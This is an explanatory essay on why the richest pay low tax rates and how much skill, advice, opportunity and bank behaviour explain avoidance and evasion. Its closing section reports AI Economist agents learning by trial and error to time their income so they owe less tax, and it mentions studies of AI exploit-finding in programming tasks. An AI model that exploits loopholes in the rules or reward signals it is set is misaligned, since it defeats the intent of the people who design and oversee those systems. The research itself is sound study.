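Some of the mechanisms are easier to see in people whose wealth is almost entirely shares in one listed company. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) follows Larry Page and Sergey Brin of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia from 2019 to 2025, using company accounts and the public filings in which insiders must disclose share sales. The paper estimates the revenue from a wealth tax that Californians will vote on in November 2026. Saez gave the tax's designers unpaid advice.

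Over the seven years, the four men's wealth increased by $723 billion. They realised $11.8 billion of capital gains, or 1.6 percent of the increase, and received $2.3 billion in pay, mostly as stock options. Their companies paid out 3.7 percent of after-tax profits as dividends. Their total taxes, including their share of corporate tax, were 19.5 percent of their economic income, compared with 31.4 percent for the US population. This weakens McBride's suggestion that the low rates would not last beyond 2020, at least for founders of technology companies.

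In 2019, 2020 and 2023, Page and Brin owed almost no California income tax on their stakes in Google's parent company, Alphabet, because they sold no stock, Alphabet paid no dividend, and each took a salary of $1. Each man's share of Alphabet's profit over the three years was about $10 billion.

Borrowing played a smaller part than the phrase "buy-borrow-die" suggests. Of the four, only Zuckerberg pledged shares as collateral, for $3.1 billion in a single year. The four gave $17.4 billion of shares to their foundations and similar funds. Donors owe no tax on the gain in the shares they give, and they can deduct the gift from their other income, up to a limit.

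### The Netherlands, France and Scandinavia

Billionaires in several European countries seem to pay even lower tax rates than American billionaires. Balkir and colleagues cite Bruil and colleagues (2025), who found that Dutch billionaires paid less than 20 percent of their economic income in tax, compared with a national average of 45 percent. Ring, Seim and Zucman (2025) found similar rates for the richest people in Norway and Sweden. In France, Bach and colleagues (2023) estimated a rate of 26 percent for the top 0.0002 percent in 2016, when the American rate was about 30 percent. The Dutch and French researchers ranked people by economic income rather than wealth, so their groups are not identical to the American one.

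In France, billionaires' individual income tax was about 2 percent of their economic income, compared with 11 percent for the American top 400. Much of the difference comes from personal holding companies, which let European owners postpone personal tax on their dividends. The United States has heavily penalised this arrangement since the 1930s. Wealthy Americans avoid much of the same tax by owning companies that pay small dividends.

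### Which methods need somebody to find an exploit?

Many of the ways the richest lower their taxes don't require anyone to discover an exploit first.

| Mechanism | What it takes | Does somebody have to discover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Profits kept inside a company | Owning shares | No |
| Gains on unsold shares | Not selling | No |
| Full expensing | Buying equipment and claiming a deduction that Congress created for the purpose | No |
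| Donating shares that have risen in value | Giving shares away instead of selling them | Hardly; advisers recommend it routinely |
| Personal holding company | Setting up a company | Once, long ago |
| Special allocations | A partnership agreement that lawyers write to save tax | Often |
| Low valuations for estate tax | Appraisals and ownership structures that reduce the declared value | Often |
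| Moving corporate profits to tax havens | Work by the company's tax department | Yes, but seldom by the shareholder |

Well-known mechanisms account for most of the income that escapes personal tax. In 2018 to 2020, the 400 richest Americans' businesses made about $143 billion of profit a year, of which about $21 billion appeared on the owners' tax returns as business income or dividends. About two-thirds of the other $122 billion was profit that C corporations had not paid out. The rest was pass-through business profit that full expensing and other deductions kept off the owners' returns. Some of those deductions may involve clever planning, but Congress intended firms to use full expensing.

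A small investor with one share of Alphabet can defer tax on its gains just as Page and Brin can, but she has much less to defer, and most of her income is probably a salary. The founders may influence whether their companies pay dividends, and advisers may tell them when to sell, but deferring the tax requires no ingenuity.

The tax rate of the 400 richest Americans fell from about 30 percent in 2010–2017 to 24 percent in 2018–2020. Balkir and colleagues attribute the fall largely to the lower corporate tax rate and smaller taxable business income. Both follow from the 2017 tax law, so the rate could fall without the richest Americans becoming better at avoiding tax.

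Methods that someone has to discover seem to save the richest less than methods that need no discovery, though the savings are harder to measure. Special allocations, which need discovery, save the top 0.01 percent by income, some 18,000 households, about $5.8 billion a year. By comparison, the 367 wealthiest households would have owed roughly $15 billion a year more, at the top federal dividend rate of 23.8 percent, if the C corporations they own had paid out all their after-tax profits. Corporate tax savings are hard to divide between the two kinds of method, because expensing and profit shifting both reduce what companies pay.

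Undervaluation may be the exploit that avoids the most tax when an estate becomes taxable. If the executors of the unmarried members of the top 400 had declared the full Forbes values, with the same deductions and tax rate, the tax would have been about 17.5 percent of wealth instead of 6.8 percent. But only about 1 percent of the group dies each year, so the lost tax is at most about 0.1 percent of the group's wealth a year, compared with the 1.3 percent it pays in all taxes.

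## Would richer people avoid more tax even if they were no more skilled?

Much of the lawful avoidance by the richest people takes no ingenuity, since anyone who owns a company can leave its profits inside it. Hiding an account or setting up a captive insurer takes more effort, yet richer people do these things more often too. They may be better at it, but they also save more from each scheme, receive income that is easier to hide, make better customers for banks that sell secrecy, and can pay advisers. Any of these could make evasion and avoidance rise with income or wealth even if everyone were equally skilled.

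### Evasion as a gamble

The Allingham and Sandmo model, which the Danish researchers adapted, treats evasion as a gamble. Suppose a taxpayer has income y, pays tax at rate τ and hides an amount e. With probability p the tax authority finds out, and she then owes the missing tax plus a penalty of θ dollars for every dollar of it. She ends the year with one of two amounts:

- (1 − τ)y + τe if the authority finds nothing
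- (1 − τ)y − θτe if it finds the hidden income

On average, a taxpayer gains 1 − p − pθ from each dollar of tax she evades, where p is the probability of an audit and θ is the penalty as a multiple of the tax. *Why do people pay taxes* (Dhami 2007) puts realistic values of p at 1 to 3 percent and of θ at 0.5 to 2, so the average gain is more than 90 cents on the dollar. People evade less than this gain would predict, which Dhami calls the "tax evasion puzzle". Third-party reporting largely resolves it.

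In the model, only the taxpayer's dislike of risk stops her from hiding all her income. Each extra dollar she hides leaves her worse off if she is caught, and a dollar matters more to her after a penalty. She stops when a dollar is worth (1 − p)/(pθ) times as much to her if she is caught as if she isn't, where p is the chance of detection and θ is the penalty rate. With p at 20 percent and θ at 75 percent, that ratio is about 5.3.

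Whether a taxpayer hides a larger share of her income as she gets richer depends on how her attitude to risk changes. If she feels the same about a gamble on 10 percent of her income whether she earns $50,000 or $50 million, she has what economists call constant relative risk aversion, and she hides the same share at every income. The share rises if she worries less about percentage losses as she gets richer, and falls if she worries more.

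Alstadsæter and colleagues point out that the basic model predicts that evasion falls at the top rather than rising steeply, because tax authorities are more likely to audit the very rich.

### Paying a fixed cost to lower the risk

Guyton and colleagues add to the gamble the option of paying a fixed cost, the same at every income, to make detection less likely. For example, the taxpayer might pay a lawyer to set up a trust to hold her account, or route her profit through several partnerships.

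In an example with invented figures, everyone hides 10 percent of their income, which would have been taxed at 40 percent, so each person evades tax worth 4 percent of income. Anyone caught pays 1.75 times the evaded tax. A taxpayer can pay $100,000 to cut the chance of being caught from 20 percent to 2 percent.

| Income | Tax evaded | Expected cost of detection, without concealment | Expected cost of detection, with concealment | Saving, less the $100,000 |
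|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $40,000 | $14,000 | $1,400 | −$87,400 |
| $5 million | $200,000 | $70,000 | $7,000 | −$37,000 |
| $10 million | $400,000 | $140,000 | $14,000 | $26,000 |
| $50 million | $2,000,000 | $700,000 | $70,000 | $530,000 |

Concealment saves 1.26 percent of income on average (0.18 × 1.75 × 4 percent), so it is worth the price only for people with incomes above about $7.9 million. They are no cleverer than people with lower incomes and face the same odds and price, but they have more tax at stake.

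The calculation ignores risk aversion, which makes concealment slightly more attractive. With logarithmic utility, a common textbook assumption, the line falls to about $7.6 million. The calculation also fixes the share hidden at 10 percent, but in the full model people choose how much to hide. They hide more when detection is less likely, so those who buy concealment also evade more. With logarithmic utility and these odds they would hide everything, so in practice something outside the gamble, such as an employer's reports, must limit them.

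Guyton and colleagues prove that a taxpayer gains from concealment above some income, provided that the share of income she wants to hide does not shrink towards zero as her income grows. Constant or decreasing relative risk aversion guarantees this condition. (They write "constant or increasing" in the main text, but the model in their appendix requires constant or decreasing.) Increasing relative risk aversion may also satisfy it if the share levels off above zero. The condition fails for someone who would hide $20,000 whether she earned $200,000 or $200 million, because her saving would never grow enough to cover the cost of concealment. It also fails if penalties are harsh enough to deter all evasion.

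The proof does not show that only people above a single income cutoff conceal income, although the researchers' simulations with constant relative risk aversion did produce such a cutoff. The researchers mention cash as a cheap method of concealment that self-employed people use at all income levels.

The example also produces something like the puzzling results of the random audits. Suppose an audit finds everything an ordinary evader hides but uncovers only one in ten of the concealed cases. Random audits would then find 10 percent of income missing below $7.9 million and 1 percent above it, even though everybody hides the same share. The rate also dropped at the top in the American audits, though more gradually.

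More frequent audits make concealment more worthwhile. If the authority in the example audited twice as many people, concealment would save twice as much and would be worth paying for from about $4 million. The IRS audits the highest earners far more often than other people, so high earners have more reason to buy protection from an ordinary audit. Guyton and colleagues conclude that more audits of the kind that miss sophisticated evasion could push people towards it, and that better audits could push them towards still more sophisticated methods, if those exist. Concealment also makes rich people more expensive to audit. In a second model, where the authority has a fixed budget, it responds by auditing fewer of them.

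The same reasoning applies to schemes of doubtful legality, where the taxpayer's main risk is losing a legal challenge. Guyton and colleagues expect low penalties in such cases, which makes the schemes more attractive. The reasoning also applies to lawful avoidance, which involves no gamble. If a legitimate captive insurer costs $100,000 a year to run, and each dollar of premium saves 37 cents of tax, the owner must pay more than about $270,000 a year in premiums before the tax saving exceeds the running cost. A corner shop's premiums would be too small for its owner to gain from this, however skilled she was.

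Alstadsæter and colleagues reject a simple fixed cost as an explanation of offshore evasion, because a shell company costs only a few hundred dollars and an offshore account even less. If concealment in the example cost $500, it would be worthwhile at incomes above about $40,000. Their objection is good for a plain secret account, though the incorporation fee leaves out the cost of finding a willing bank and someone trustworthy to run the company. It is weaker for a captive insurer or a chain of partnerships, which need contracts, accounts and tax returns every year.

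### Income that nobody else reports

Guyton and colleagues suggest thinking of third-party reporting as an upper limit on how much a taxpayer can evade. This limit is much looser for people with the highest incomes. Among the bottom 90 percent of Americans by income, less than 5 percent of reported income comes through pass-through businesses. In the top 0.1 percent, about 45 percent of interest and capital gains and 30 percent of dividends come through such businesses. A broker reports a client's dividends directly to the IRS, but dividends that pass through a partnership appear on the partnership's own statement, which takes examiners more work to check.

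Richer people can hide a much larger share of their income than others who are equally willing and skilled, because more of it comes from sources that third parties do not fully report. Suppose everyone hides a fifth of that kind of income. People in the bottom 99 percent get about 90 percent of their income from wages and pensions, so they would hide roughly 2 percent of their total income. People in the top 0.01 percent by income get about two-thirds of theirs from businesses, capital gains and similar sources, so they would hide about 13 percent. The rate of a fifth is invented, and capital gains are probably harder to hide than business profit.

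Self-employment does not have the same effect. About 45 percent of self-employed Danes evade tax, according to random audits that Alstadsæter and colleagues cite, but self-employment accounts for only 6 percent of Danish output. The self-employed are also found throughout the wealth distribution, with plumbers in the middle and lawyers near the top. Scandinavian evasion rises with wealth mainly because the richest live on returns from assets, which they could move abroad.

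People's opportunities to pay less tax depend partly on their own choices. Before 2014, an American who moved her shares from a New York broker to a Swiss bank removed the dividends from third-party reporting, which Guyton and colleagues count as a form of concealment. Business owners can also try to label ordinary profit as capital gains, which are taxed at a lower rate. People who choose these options may be more skilled, so comparing people with the same type of income could hide some of the effect of skill.

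Opportunity also explains little of why offshore evasion rises with wealth. At the time of the HSBC leak, offshore banks told foreign tax authorities almost nothing about any of their customers. Alstadsæter and colleagues note that a household with $2 million could hide assets as easily as one with $50 million, but the richer household was much more likely to do it.

### Why secrecy banks prefer a few very rich clients

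Alstadsæter and colleagues explain the gradient by considering the bank as well as the taxpayer. A bank that hides money earns fees on the wealth it manages, but each additional client raises its chance of exposure, for instance because more files and more staff make a leak more likely. It therefore prefers to hide a given amount of money for as few people as possible.

Suppose a bank wants to manage $1 billion for a fee of 1 percent a year. It can take 50 clients with $20 million each or 1,000 clients with $1 million each, earning $10 million either way. If each client brings an independent 0.1 percent chance of exposure a year, the bank's yearly risk is about 5 percent with 50 clients and about 63 percent with 1,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why a bank might turn away a millionaire who is as eager and as careful as a billionaire.

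In practice, private banks often require at least $10 million or $20 million in assets, and they court the very rich at invitation-only events. Anyone below the minimum cannot buy the service at any price. This answers the objection that shell companies are cheap, because a low setup fee matters little if no bank will take the customer. The model also works when several banks compete.

In the model, a secrecy bank serves fewer people when wealth is more concentrated, because it can earn its fees from a smaller group. The number of clients at HSBC's Swiss bank fell by two-thirds between 2006 and 2014, while the average account grew from $3.7 million to $6.6 million. That fits the model, but the leak probably drove some clients away, and tax authorities were getting better information. Alstadsæter and colleagues list rising inequality as only one possible cause.

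If the average HSBC account held only $3.7 million, the bank cannot have required every client to deposit $10 million. Alstadsæter and colleagues suggest that Swiss banks served a broader public in the 1950s and 1960s, when wealth was more evenly spread, which would explain why some evaders in the files are older and only moderately rich. The supply of secret accounts seems a plausible reason for much of the rise in evasion with wealth, but nobody has measured how many people wanted a secret account and could not get one.

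If banks' fear of exposure limits evasion, penalties on banks should reduce evasion. Since 2009, 80 Swiss banks have admitted helping Americans evade tax, but when the study appeared in 2019, the US government had managed to close only three, all fairly small.

### Who finds the scheme and who buys it

A client needs money to buy a tax scheme and the willingness to use it, but somebody else may supply the skill. The sociologist Brooke Harrington studied wealth managers partly by training as one, according to Mindscape's *Brooke Harrington on Offshore Wealth as a Complex System*. *Complex Systems of Secrecy* (Chang, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) used leaked records to trace the ties between very rich clients and their lawyers, accountants and other advisers. It describes the advisers as creating and running the oligarchs' offshore arrangements, and suggests that sanctions on advisers might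 disrupt hidden money more than sanctions on clients do. That would make sense if the advisers had most of the know-how and clients could not easily replace them.

Dartmouth's *The Patterns of Elites Who Conceal Their Assets Offshore* (2025) reports that an oligarch's home country correlates with how he achieves secrecy. Shared advisers could produce this pattern, and *Secrecy Strategies* (2024) calls for closer scrutiny of wealth managers' role in creating it. But corruption, weak courts or other conditions in a country could also lead people there to similar methods independently. The correlation suggests that individual cleverness is not the main influence on the choice of method, but it does not show who makes the choice.

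Tax preparers may influence ordinary taxpayers in a similar way. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues found in *Tax Professionals* that Italian taxpayers evade more when the other customers of the same professional evade more. They found evidence that this happens both because taxpayers who want to evade choose professionals who tolerate it and because professionals spread useful information among their customers. For example, an accountant with 200 clients can learn which claims the tax authority questions. A client who files one return a year cannot learn this alone, but can use the accountant's knowledge to evade as an expert would. Taxpayers who choose a tolerant accountant do so on their own initiative, but the choice reflects their willingness to cheat more than their skill.

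The division of labour is clearer in the American schemes, where investors in a syndicated conservation easement buy into an arrangement that somebody else has organised, sometimes without knowing it. Complicated structures can also arise without a clever plan. Partnerships that own other partnerships become much more common as owners' incomes rise within the top 1 percent, and about 15 percent of partnership income flows in circles within these networks. Guyton and colleagues cite Love's suggestion that such circles probably grow as partnerships buy into one another, without any intent to defraud. Complexity still seems to shelter unpaid tax. Hess and colleagues (2024), whom they also cite, estimate that audits recover $20 per dollar spent on tiered partnerships and $10 on simple ones.

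One could reply that expertise counts even when it is bought. A captive insurer saves tax only because somebody understood the insurance rules, and the Treasury loses the same amount whether that person was the owner or her lawyer. On this view, we should judge a household's skill together with that of its advisers, so a billionaire with a team of tax lawyers is a more capable taxpayer than a dentist with one accountant.

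Somebody with skill does have to find an exploit before anyone can use it, but skill explains less about why avoidance rises with income. If one lawyer designs a scheme and sells it for $100,000 to everybody who earns enough to profit from it, use of the scheme will rise with income, even though the lawyer applied her skill once and every buyer received the same product. That pattern would reflect who could profit from the scheme, and would look the same if an average lawyer had designed it.

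Richer people also have more skilled advisers, because the best advisers can charge the most and their fees are worth paying only for clients with a great deal of tax to save. Better advice probably helps the richest avoid more tax, but they have it because they are rich. To isolate the effect of skill, researchers would have to compare strong and weak advisers with similar clients and see whether the strong ones find more schemes, or subtler ones. The Italian study compares professionals by their tolerance for evasion, so it cannot show this.

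### Why do hiders conceal the same share at every level of wealth?

Scandinavians who hid money at HSBC kept about 40 percent of their wealth there, whether they had a few million dollars or more than $40 million. Any explanation of why richer people avoid more tax has to be consistent with this.

In the basic gamble, richer people would hide a larger share if they were better at concealment, because people hide more when detection is less likely. The flat share is therefore evidence against greater skill among the clients themselves. It is weaker evidence about the bank's skill. If the bank gave all its clients the same protection, they would all face similar odds of detection, and a skilled client would have no particular advantage.

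The fixed-cost model fits the flat share well. The cost determines who pays for concealment, but it matters less for how much they hide as their income grows. With constant relative risk aversion, the share hidden then levels off at the same value for everyone rich enough. *An Evasive Topic*, a review of the theory, also treats whether to evade at all as a separate decision. The match is inexact because the model is about hidden income, while the leaks are about hidden wealth.

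A bank's preference for rich clients also mainly affects who gets an account. But a strict minimum deposit would make the share of wealth that clients hide fall as their wealth rises. With a $10 million minimum, a family with $15 million would have to hide at least two-thirds of its fortune to get an account, while a family with $100 million could hide a tenth. The HSBC records show no such decline, so if the bank selected clients by wealth, it must have done so more loosely.

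The opportunity explanation predicts a flat share only if people at every level of wealth can move about the same proportion of their assets abroad. Stocks and bank deposits are easy to move, while houses and family firms are not, so an equal proportion would be something of a coincidence.

Skill is a slightly more plausible explanation in Colombia, where the hidden share was somewhat higher among the wealthiest 0.01 percent than among people below them. The very rich may have been better at concealment, but they may also have been less afraid of losing a given percentage of what they had.

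## At the same income, do more able people avoid more tax?

Testing the effect of ability requires comparing people with similar incomes, using a measure of ability that does not depend on how well they have done in life. Sweden has the data for this, because its military tested most young men for decades and its tax authority keeps records on everybody. Bastani and Waldenström (2021) linked the test scores to the tax records in *The ability gradient in tax responsiveness*.

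At about 18, before university or a career, the men took tests of reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial ability and technical understanding. Bastani and Waldenström averaged the four scores and divided the men into ten groups, or deciles, from least to most able. They then looked at the men's tax records for 2012 to 2016, when the men were between 37 and 65. About a third of men have no score, mainly because they were not citizens, were chronically ill or were in prison.

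### How researchers measure bunching

Swedes pay central government income tax on pay above a threshold. In these years the threshold was between 414,000 and 433,900 kronor (roughly €41,400 to €43,400), in the upper middle of the income distribution. In most years, people kept 20 öre less of each krona they earned above it.

If nobody reacted to the threshold, the number of men at each income would change smoothly on either side of it. If some men hold their taxable pay down to the threshold, a peak appears there, which economists call bunching. Bastani and Waldenström measured the peak in three steps:

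1. They counted the men in each band of 1,000 kronor, up to 50,000 kronor either side of the threshold.
2. They fitted a smooth curve to these counts, leaving out the bands within 5,000 kronor of the threshold. The curve estimates how many men each band would hold without the tax jump.
3. They added up the men above the curve near the threshold and divided by the curve's average height there. The result is the "excess mass".

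Suppose the curve predicts 100 men in each band, and every man who would have earned up to 2,000 kronor above the threshold cuts his taxable pay to reach it. The 200 men from those two bands then pile up at the threshold, and the excess mass is 2. An excess mass of 2 therefore implies that men just above the threshold cut their taxable pay by about 2,000 kronor on average. Bastani and Waldenström also found no unusual peaks at these incomes in earlier years, before the threshold existed.

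| Men, by test score at 18 | Excess mass at the threshold | Implied average cut in taxable pay |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom decile | 1.07 | about 1,070 kronor (€107) |
| Fifth decile | 1.48 | about 1,480 kronor (€148) |
| All men | 1.60 | about 1,600 kronor (€160) |
| Top decile | 2.70 | about 2,700 kronor (€270) |

Bunching rises almost steadily with ability. Bastani and Waldenström say the top ability decile responds twice as strongly as the average man and three times as strongly as the bottom decile. Their estimates give ratios closer to 1.7 and 2.5, although a ratio of three is within the margin of error.

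The differences are proportionally large, but the amounts of money are small. A cut of 2,700 kronor is about 0.6 percent of the men's pay and saves at most 540 kronor (about €54) a year in central government tax. This is an average over many men who do nothing and a few who do a lot. Bunching is a poor measure of how much those few save, because a man who would have earned 900,000 kronor and reports 424,000 adds one person to the peak, just as a man who cut his pay by 1,000 does.

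### Salaries that become dividends

Most of the ability gradient comes from men who own and manage an incorporated firm. Sweden taxes income from work and income from capital separately, and lets these owners pay 20 percent tax on some dividends from their own firms.

Suppose a consultant owns a company that earns 800,000 kronor before it pays him. If he takes it all as salary, he owes central government tax on everything above 424,000 kronor. If he instead pays himself 424,000 kronor and takes much of the rest as dividends, the total tax is lower, even including the tax the company pays. He does the same work either way, but in the second case his tax records show a middling salary and some investment income. Swedish rules limit how much an owner can take as dividends, but a 2006 reform made them much more lenient.

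Three of Bastani and Waldenström's findings point to this mechanism. Owners of incorporated and unincorporated businesses both bunch sharply, but bunching rises with ability only among the incorporated owners. Men at the threshold are much more likely than men with slightly higher or lower pay to receive over 10,000 kronor in dividends, and this difference also rises with ability only among incorporated owners. The low-tax dividends account for all of that rise. Unincorporated owners can also move income from labour to capital, but they can usually move less of it, and it is taxed at 30 percent.

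The gradient also exists among employees, but it is much smaller. Employees in the bottom decile of ability do not bunch at all, and those in the top decile bunch a little, partly because more able men at the threshold had contracts for shorter hours. Working shorter hours is a response to tax but hardly avoidance, since a man who works less also earns less.

More able men are also more likely to own incorporated firms, so comparing people with the same kind of income leaves out part of the effect that skill might have on tax avoidance.

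### Could something other than ability explain the pattern?

Men who scored well at 18 may also have had richer parents, better health or more self-confidence, any of which might help them run a company. The military records allow a partial check, because the army also measured each man's height, grip strength and fitness on an exercise bicycle. All three rise with income, as test scores do, but none has a clear relationship with bunching, and among the self-employed the relationship is sometimes negative. Bunching is therefore not associated with every trait that rises with income.

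Psychologists also interviewed the conscripts and gave them a score for traits such as social maturity and emotional stability. Bunching rises with this score among employees but not among the self-employed, which suggests that shifting income into dividends depends more on reasoning than on personality. Bastani and Waldenström suggest that employees with good social skills may be better at negotiating a salary at the threshold.

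They argue that the results show a causal effect of ability, because the men took the tests 20 to 50 years before earning the income. The timing rules out an effect of income on test scores, but not a common cause, such as a family that owned a business and also gave its son a good education. Adding detailed controls for the men's own education barely changed the gradient.

A harder problem is that the study compares men with the same taxable pay, not the same total income. The consultant with 424,000 kronor in salary and a large dividend is much richer than an engineer on the same salary, and has more to save by shifting income. If more able owners run more profitable firms, they would bunch more even with the same understanding of the rules. Bastani and Waldenström control for whether a man received dividends, but that does not hold his firm's profit constant. Larger potential savings could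 therefore explain part of the ability gradient.

Paid advice is a less likely explanation in Sweden than it would be in America, because few Swedes use professional tax preparers, though company owners may well have accountants.

### Using a shelter and discovering one

Taking salary as dividends fits the definition of an exploit, since the owner follows the rules while defeating the purpose of a progressive tax on work. But nobody had to discover it, because the law sets out the lower rate. Bastani and Waldenström cite research finding that dividends rose after the 2006 reform, mostly because owners relabelled income from work. The men needed to know the threshold each year, understand that dividends were taxed less, and set their salary accordingly. The study measures how well people use a known exploit, so it cannot show whether abler people find more new ones.

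The threshold, about €42,000 of income from work, is also far below the top of the distribution. Setting up a foundation or a chain of holding companies is much harder than choosing a salary, so skill might matter more for billionaires. But it might also matter less, because they can hire people to do this for them.

The main sample consists of men, because the army tested very few women. Bastani and Waldenström used school grades as a rough substitute for the tests and found that bunching rises more steeply with grades among men than among women. Women also bunched less overall, with an excess mass of 0.90 against 1.49 for men in the same sample. This is partly because women own companies less often, but even among company owners, bunching seems to rise more steeply with grades for men. Grades also reflect effort, and their correlation with the test scores is only about 0.45.

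### A wealth tax and the French self-employed

The Swedish wealth tax provides a second test using the same military records. Seim (2017), in *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes*, found that people lowered their taxable wealth mainly by evading or avoiding the tax, and hardly changed their saving. He compared self-reported assets with data the tax agency did not have, and attributed about a third of the response to under-reported values.

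In an early draft, *Real or Evasion Responses to the Wealth Tax?* (2012), Seim reported that high-skilled people responded more to the tax. The published evidence is weaker. According to Bastani and Waldenström, Seim split taxpayers at the median test score and found a higher estimated response in the abler half, but the difference was not significant.

These results conflict less than they appear to. The income-tax gradient is steepest among the ablest men, and a split at the median hides much of that. The same split in Bastani and Waldenström's data would probably give an excess mass of around 1.3 for the lower half and 1.9 for the upper half, a much smaller contrast than between the top and bottom deciles. Seim's sample may have been too small to detect a difference of that size. Ability might also matter less for the wealth tax, because leaving an asset off a return or undervaluing it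 takes more nerve than insight.

*Tax Simplicity and Heterogeneous Learning*, by Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, studied self-employed people in France, who could choose between three tax regimes that differed in tax owed and paperwork required. The simpler regimes are open only to people below certain limits. The self-employed took time to learn the regimes, and large numbers of them reported just below the limits. Bastani and Waldenström report that the study also found that more educated people adopted better filing strategies. Education is related to ability, but it also reflects upbringing and opportunity.

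There are two reasons to be careful about treating this as evidence of skill. First, some people who seem to choose badly may prefer simpler accounts. Aghion and colleagues value simplicity at up to €650 a year per person, and a later version of the study, *Tax Simplicity or Simplicity of Evasion?* by Aghion, Gravoueille and colleagues, values it at €49 to €495 a year. Somebody who pays €300 more tax to keep simpler accounts may therefore not have made a mistake. Second, the later version concludes that evasion explains some of the bunching. A plumber whose sales are slightly above the limit can stay in the simple regime by leaving out a few invoices, which takes little education.

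Education and the ability that test scores measure thus both seem to help people choose among options that the tax system already offers. This agrees with other research that Bastani and Waldenström cite, in which people with higher test scores make fewer financial mistakes and put less money into expensive investment funds. They also cite a study by Kallunki and colleagues (2019) that links company auditors' ability to better audits. This hints that professionals' ability matters too, but company auditors check accounts and do not design tax schemes.

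### Does ability keep rising among the highest earners?

Skill can explain why avoidance rises towards the extreme top only if people there are more able than people just below them, and in Sweden they may not be. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, examined 59,000 men who had taken the military's cognitive test. Ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, which is higher than about five people in six. The top 1 percent by wage scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The researchers think luck and social background probably play a large part at the top (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

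The plateau in ability starts well above the tax threshold that Bastani and Waldenström studied, so they measured the ability gradient where ability and pay still rise together. If the plateau is real, top executives are on average no more able than well-paid managers, so ability cannot explain why the executives avoid more tax.

But studies of Finland and Norway did not find the plateau. Terviö's *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023) repeated the analysis with Finnish military tests. The results for Finland and Sweden are very similar for the lower 90 percent of earners, but in Finland average ability rises faster and faster towards the top. About 29 percent of Finns in the top 1 percent by earnings had the highest of the nine possible test grades, which is meant for the top 4 percent of test-takers. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö later found the same shape in Norway. They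 also report, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), that the lowest scores are almost absent among top earners. The Finnish and Norwegian samples each include over 350,000 men, many more than the Swedish one.

Terviö called the difference a mystery, but one of his suggestions is that Swedish and Finnish data may divide income differently between labour and capital. Tax avoidance could cause this. Bastani and Waldenström found that able Swedish company owners hold their salaries down to about €42,000 and take the rest as dividends. In a ranking by wages, these men fall from the top to the middle, and average ability does spike exactly at the tax threshold. Their absence from the top would make high earners look less able than they are. Nobody has tested whether enough owners do this to produce the plateau. When Terviö left business income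 out of the Finnish data, his results barely changed, which counts somewhat against the idea.

None of these studies can describe the top 0.01 percent. The Swedish sample would contain about six such men. The Finnish file is larger, but it replaces every wage in the top 1 percent with that group's median, so a surgeon and the head of a large bank have the same recorded wage. All three studies rank people by earnings from work, but the very richest Scandinavians live mainly on their wealth, which they may have inherited.

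Bunching is about two and a half times as high in the top tenth of ability as in the bottom tenth. Offshore evasion rises about fivefold in the amnesty data, and thirteenfold in the HSBC files, between the lower half of Scandinavia's top 1 percent by wealth and its top 0.01 percent. Those two wealth groups must differ far less in ability than the ablest and least able tenths of the population do. So unless ability matters much more for hiding assets than for choosing a salary, it can explain only a small part of the rise in offshore evasion.

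### How low earners learn an exploit

Low earners use exploits too when they know about them. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) is an American payment to people with low earnings, mostly parents. It grows as earnings rise, stays level for a stretch and then shrinks. Some self-employed people report exactly the earnings that produce the largest refund.

*Using Differences in Knowledge across Neighborhoods* (Chetty, Friedman and Saez, 2013) uses the share of people who do this in each postal district as a measure of how well residents understand the credit. The share varies widely between districts. Because it could also reflect dishonesty, the paper then looks at wages, which employers report to the tax authority. It compares parents' wages before and after the birth of a child, which changes how much credit a family can get. Compared with parents elsewhere, those in high-knowledge districts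 changed their wage earnings sharply to get a larger refund. Most of the increase in refunds came from people who raised their earnings.

The working paper, Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2012), estimates the elasticity of earnings at 0.21 on average and 0.58 in high-knowledge neighbourhoods. If the credit raised what a worker kept of each extra dollar by 10 percent, earnings would rise by about 2 percent in a typical place and 6 percent in a well-informed one. This nearly threefold difference is similar in proportion to the difference between Sweden's most and least able men. The two comparisons involve different taxes and different behaviour, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But the neighbourhood comparison does show that information can change how people respond to a tax rule by about as much as a very large difference in test scores.

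The study compares changes within neighbourhoods to allow for lasting differences between the residents of different neighbourhoods. The people with the knowledge had low incomes, and may have heard about the credit from relatives, colleagues or a local tax preparer, much as an Italian accountant's customers benefit from what he learns from his other customers. A simple exploit can spread this way to people who would never have worked it out from the tax code.

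Something similar may have happened in Sweden. An earlier study found no bunching among Swedish employees between 1999 and 2005, but Bastani and Waldenström found some in 2012 to 2016. They also report that bunching increased over time among the men they studied. The men's test scores date from when they were 18, so greater ability cannot explain the increase. They may have learned where the threshold was, or the looser dividend rules after 2006 may have given more of them a reason to care about it.

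## Do AI systems find exploits in tax rules and reward signals, and do stronger ones find more?

AI researchers can give a weaker and a stronger system the same task under the same rules and count how often each uses an exploit, whereas tax researchers cannot change how able a taxpayer is. Most of these AI experiments use programming tasks, but a few involve tax rules.

### Agents that learned to time their income

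*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) simulates an economy in which four AI agents collect wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. Each run lasts ten tax periods. Another learning system acts as the government, setting tax rates at the start of each period and sharing out the revenue equally at the end. The agents began with no knowledge of economics and learned by trial and error.

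The AI agents learned to avoid tax by timing their income. In the published example, the most skilled agent alternated between high and low incomes and owed less tax than if it had earned the same total evenly over time.

Whether this saves tax depends on the shape of the tax schedule. Suppose an agent earns 200 coins over two periods:

| Tax schedule | Tax if it earns 100 in each period | Tax if it earns 200 in one period and nothing in the other |
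|---|---|---|
| Falling rates: 40% on the first 100 coins, 20% above | 80 | 60 |
| Rising rates: 20% on the first 100 coins, 40% above | 40 | 60 |

When tax rates fall as income rises, people owe less if they earn everything at once, because more of their income is taxed at the low rate. Under an ordinary progressive income tax, where rates rise with income, they owe less if they spread their income evenly. A consultant who would otherwise earn 200 this year and nothing next year saves 20 by sending half her invoices after New Year. Zheng and colleagues saw agents do the opposite, alternating between high and low incomes under two schedules whose rates fell over part of the range.

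The simulation cannot show whether cleverer agents avoid more tax. "Skill" here means earning power, and all four agents shared a neural network, so none was better at learning than the others.

### Language models and real tax law

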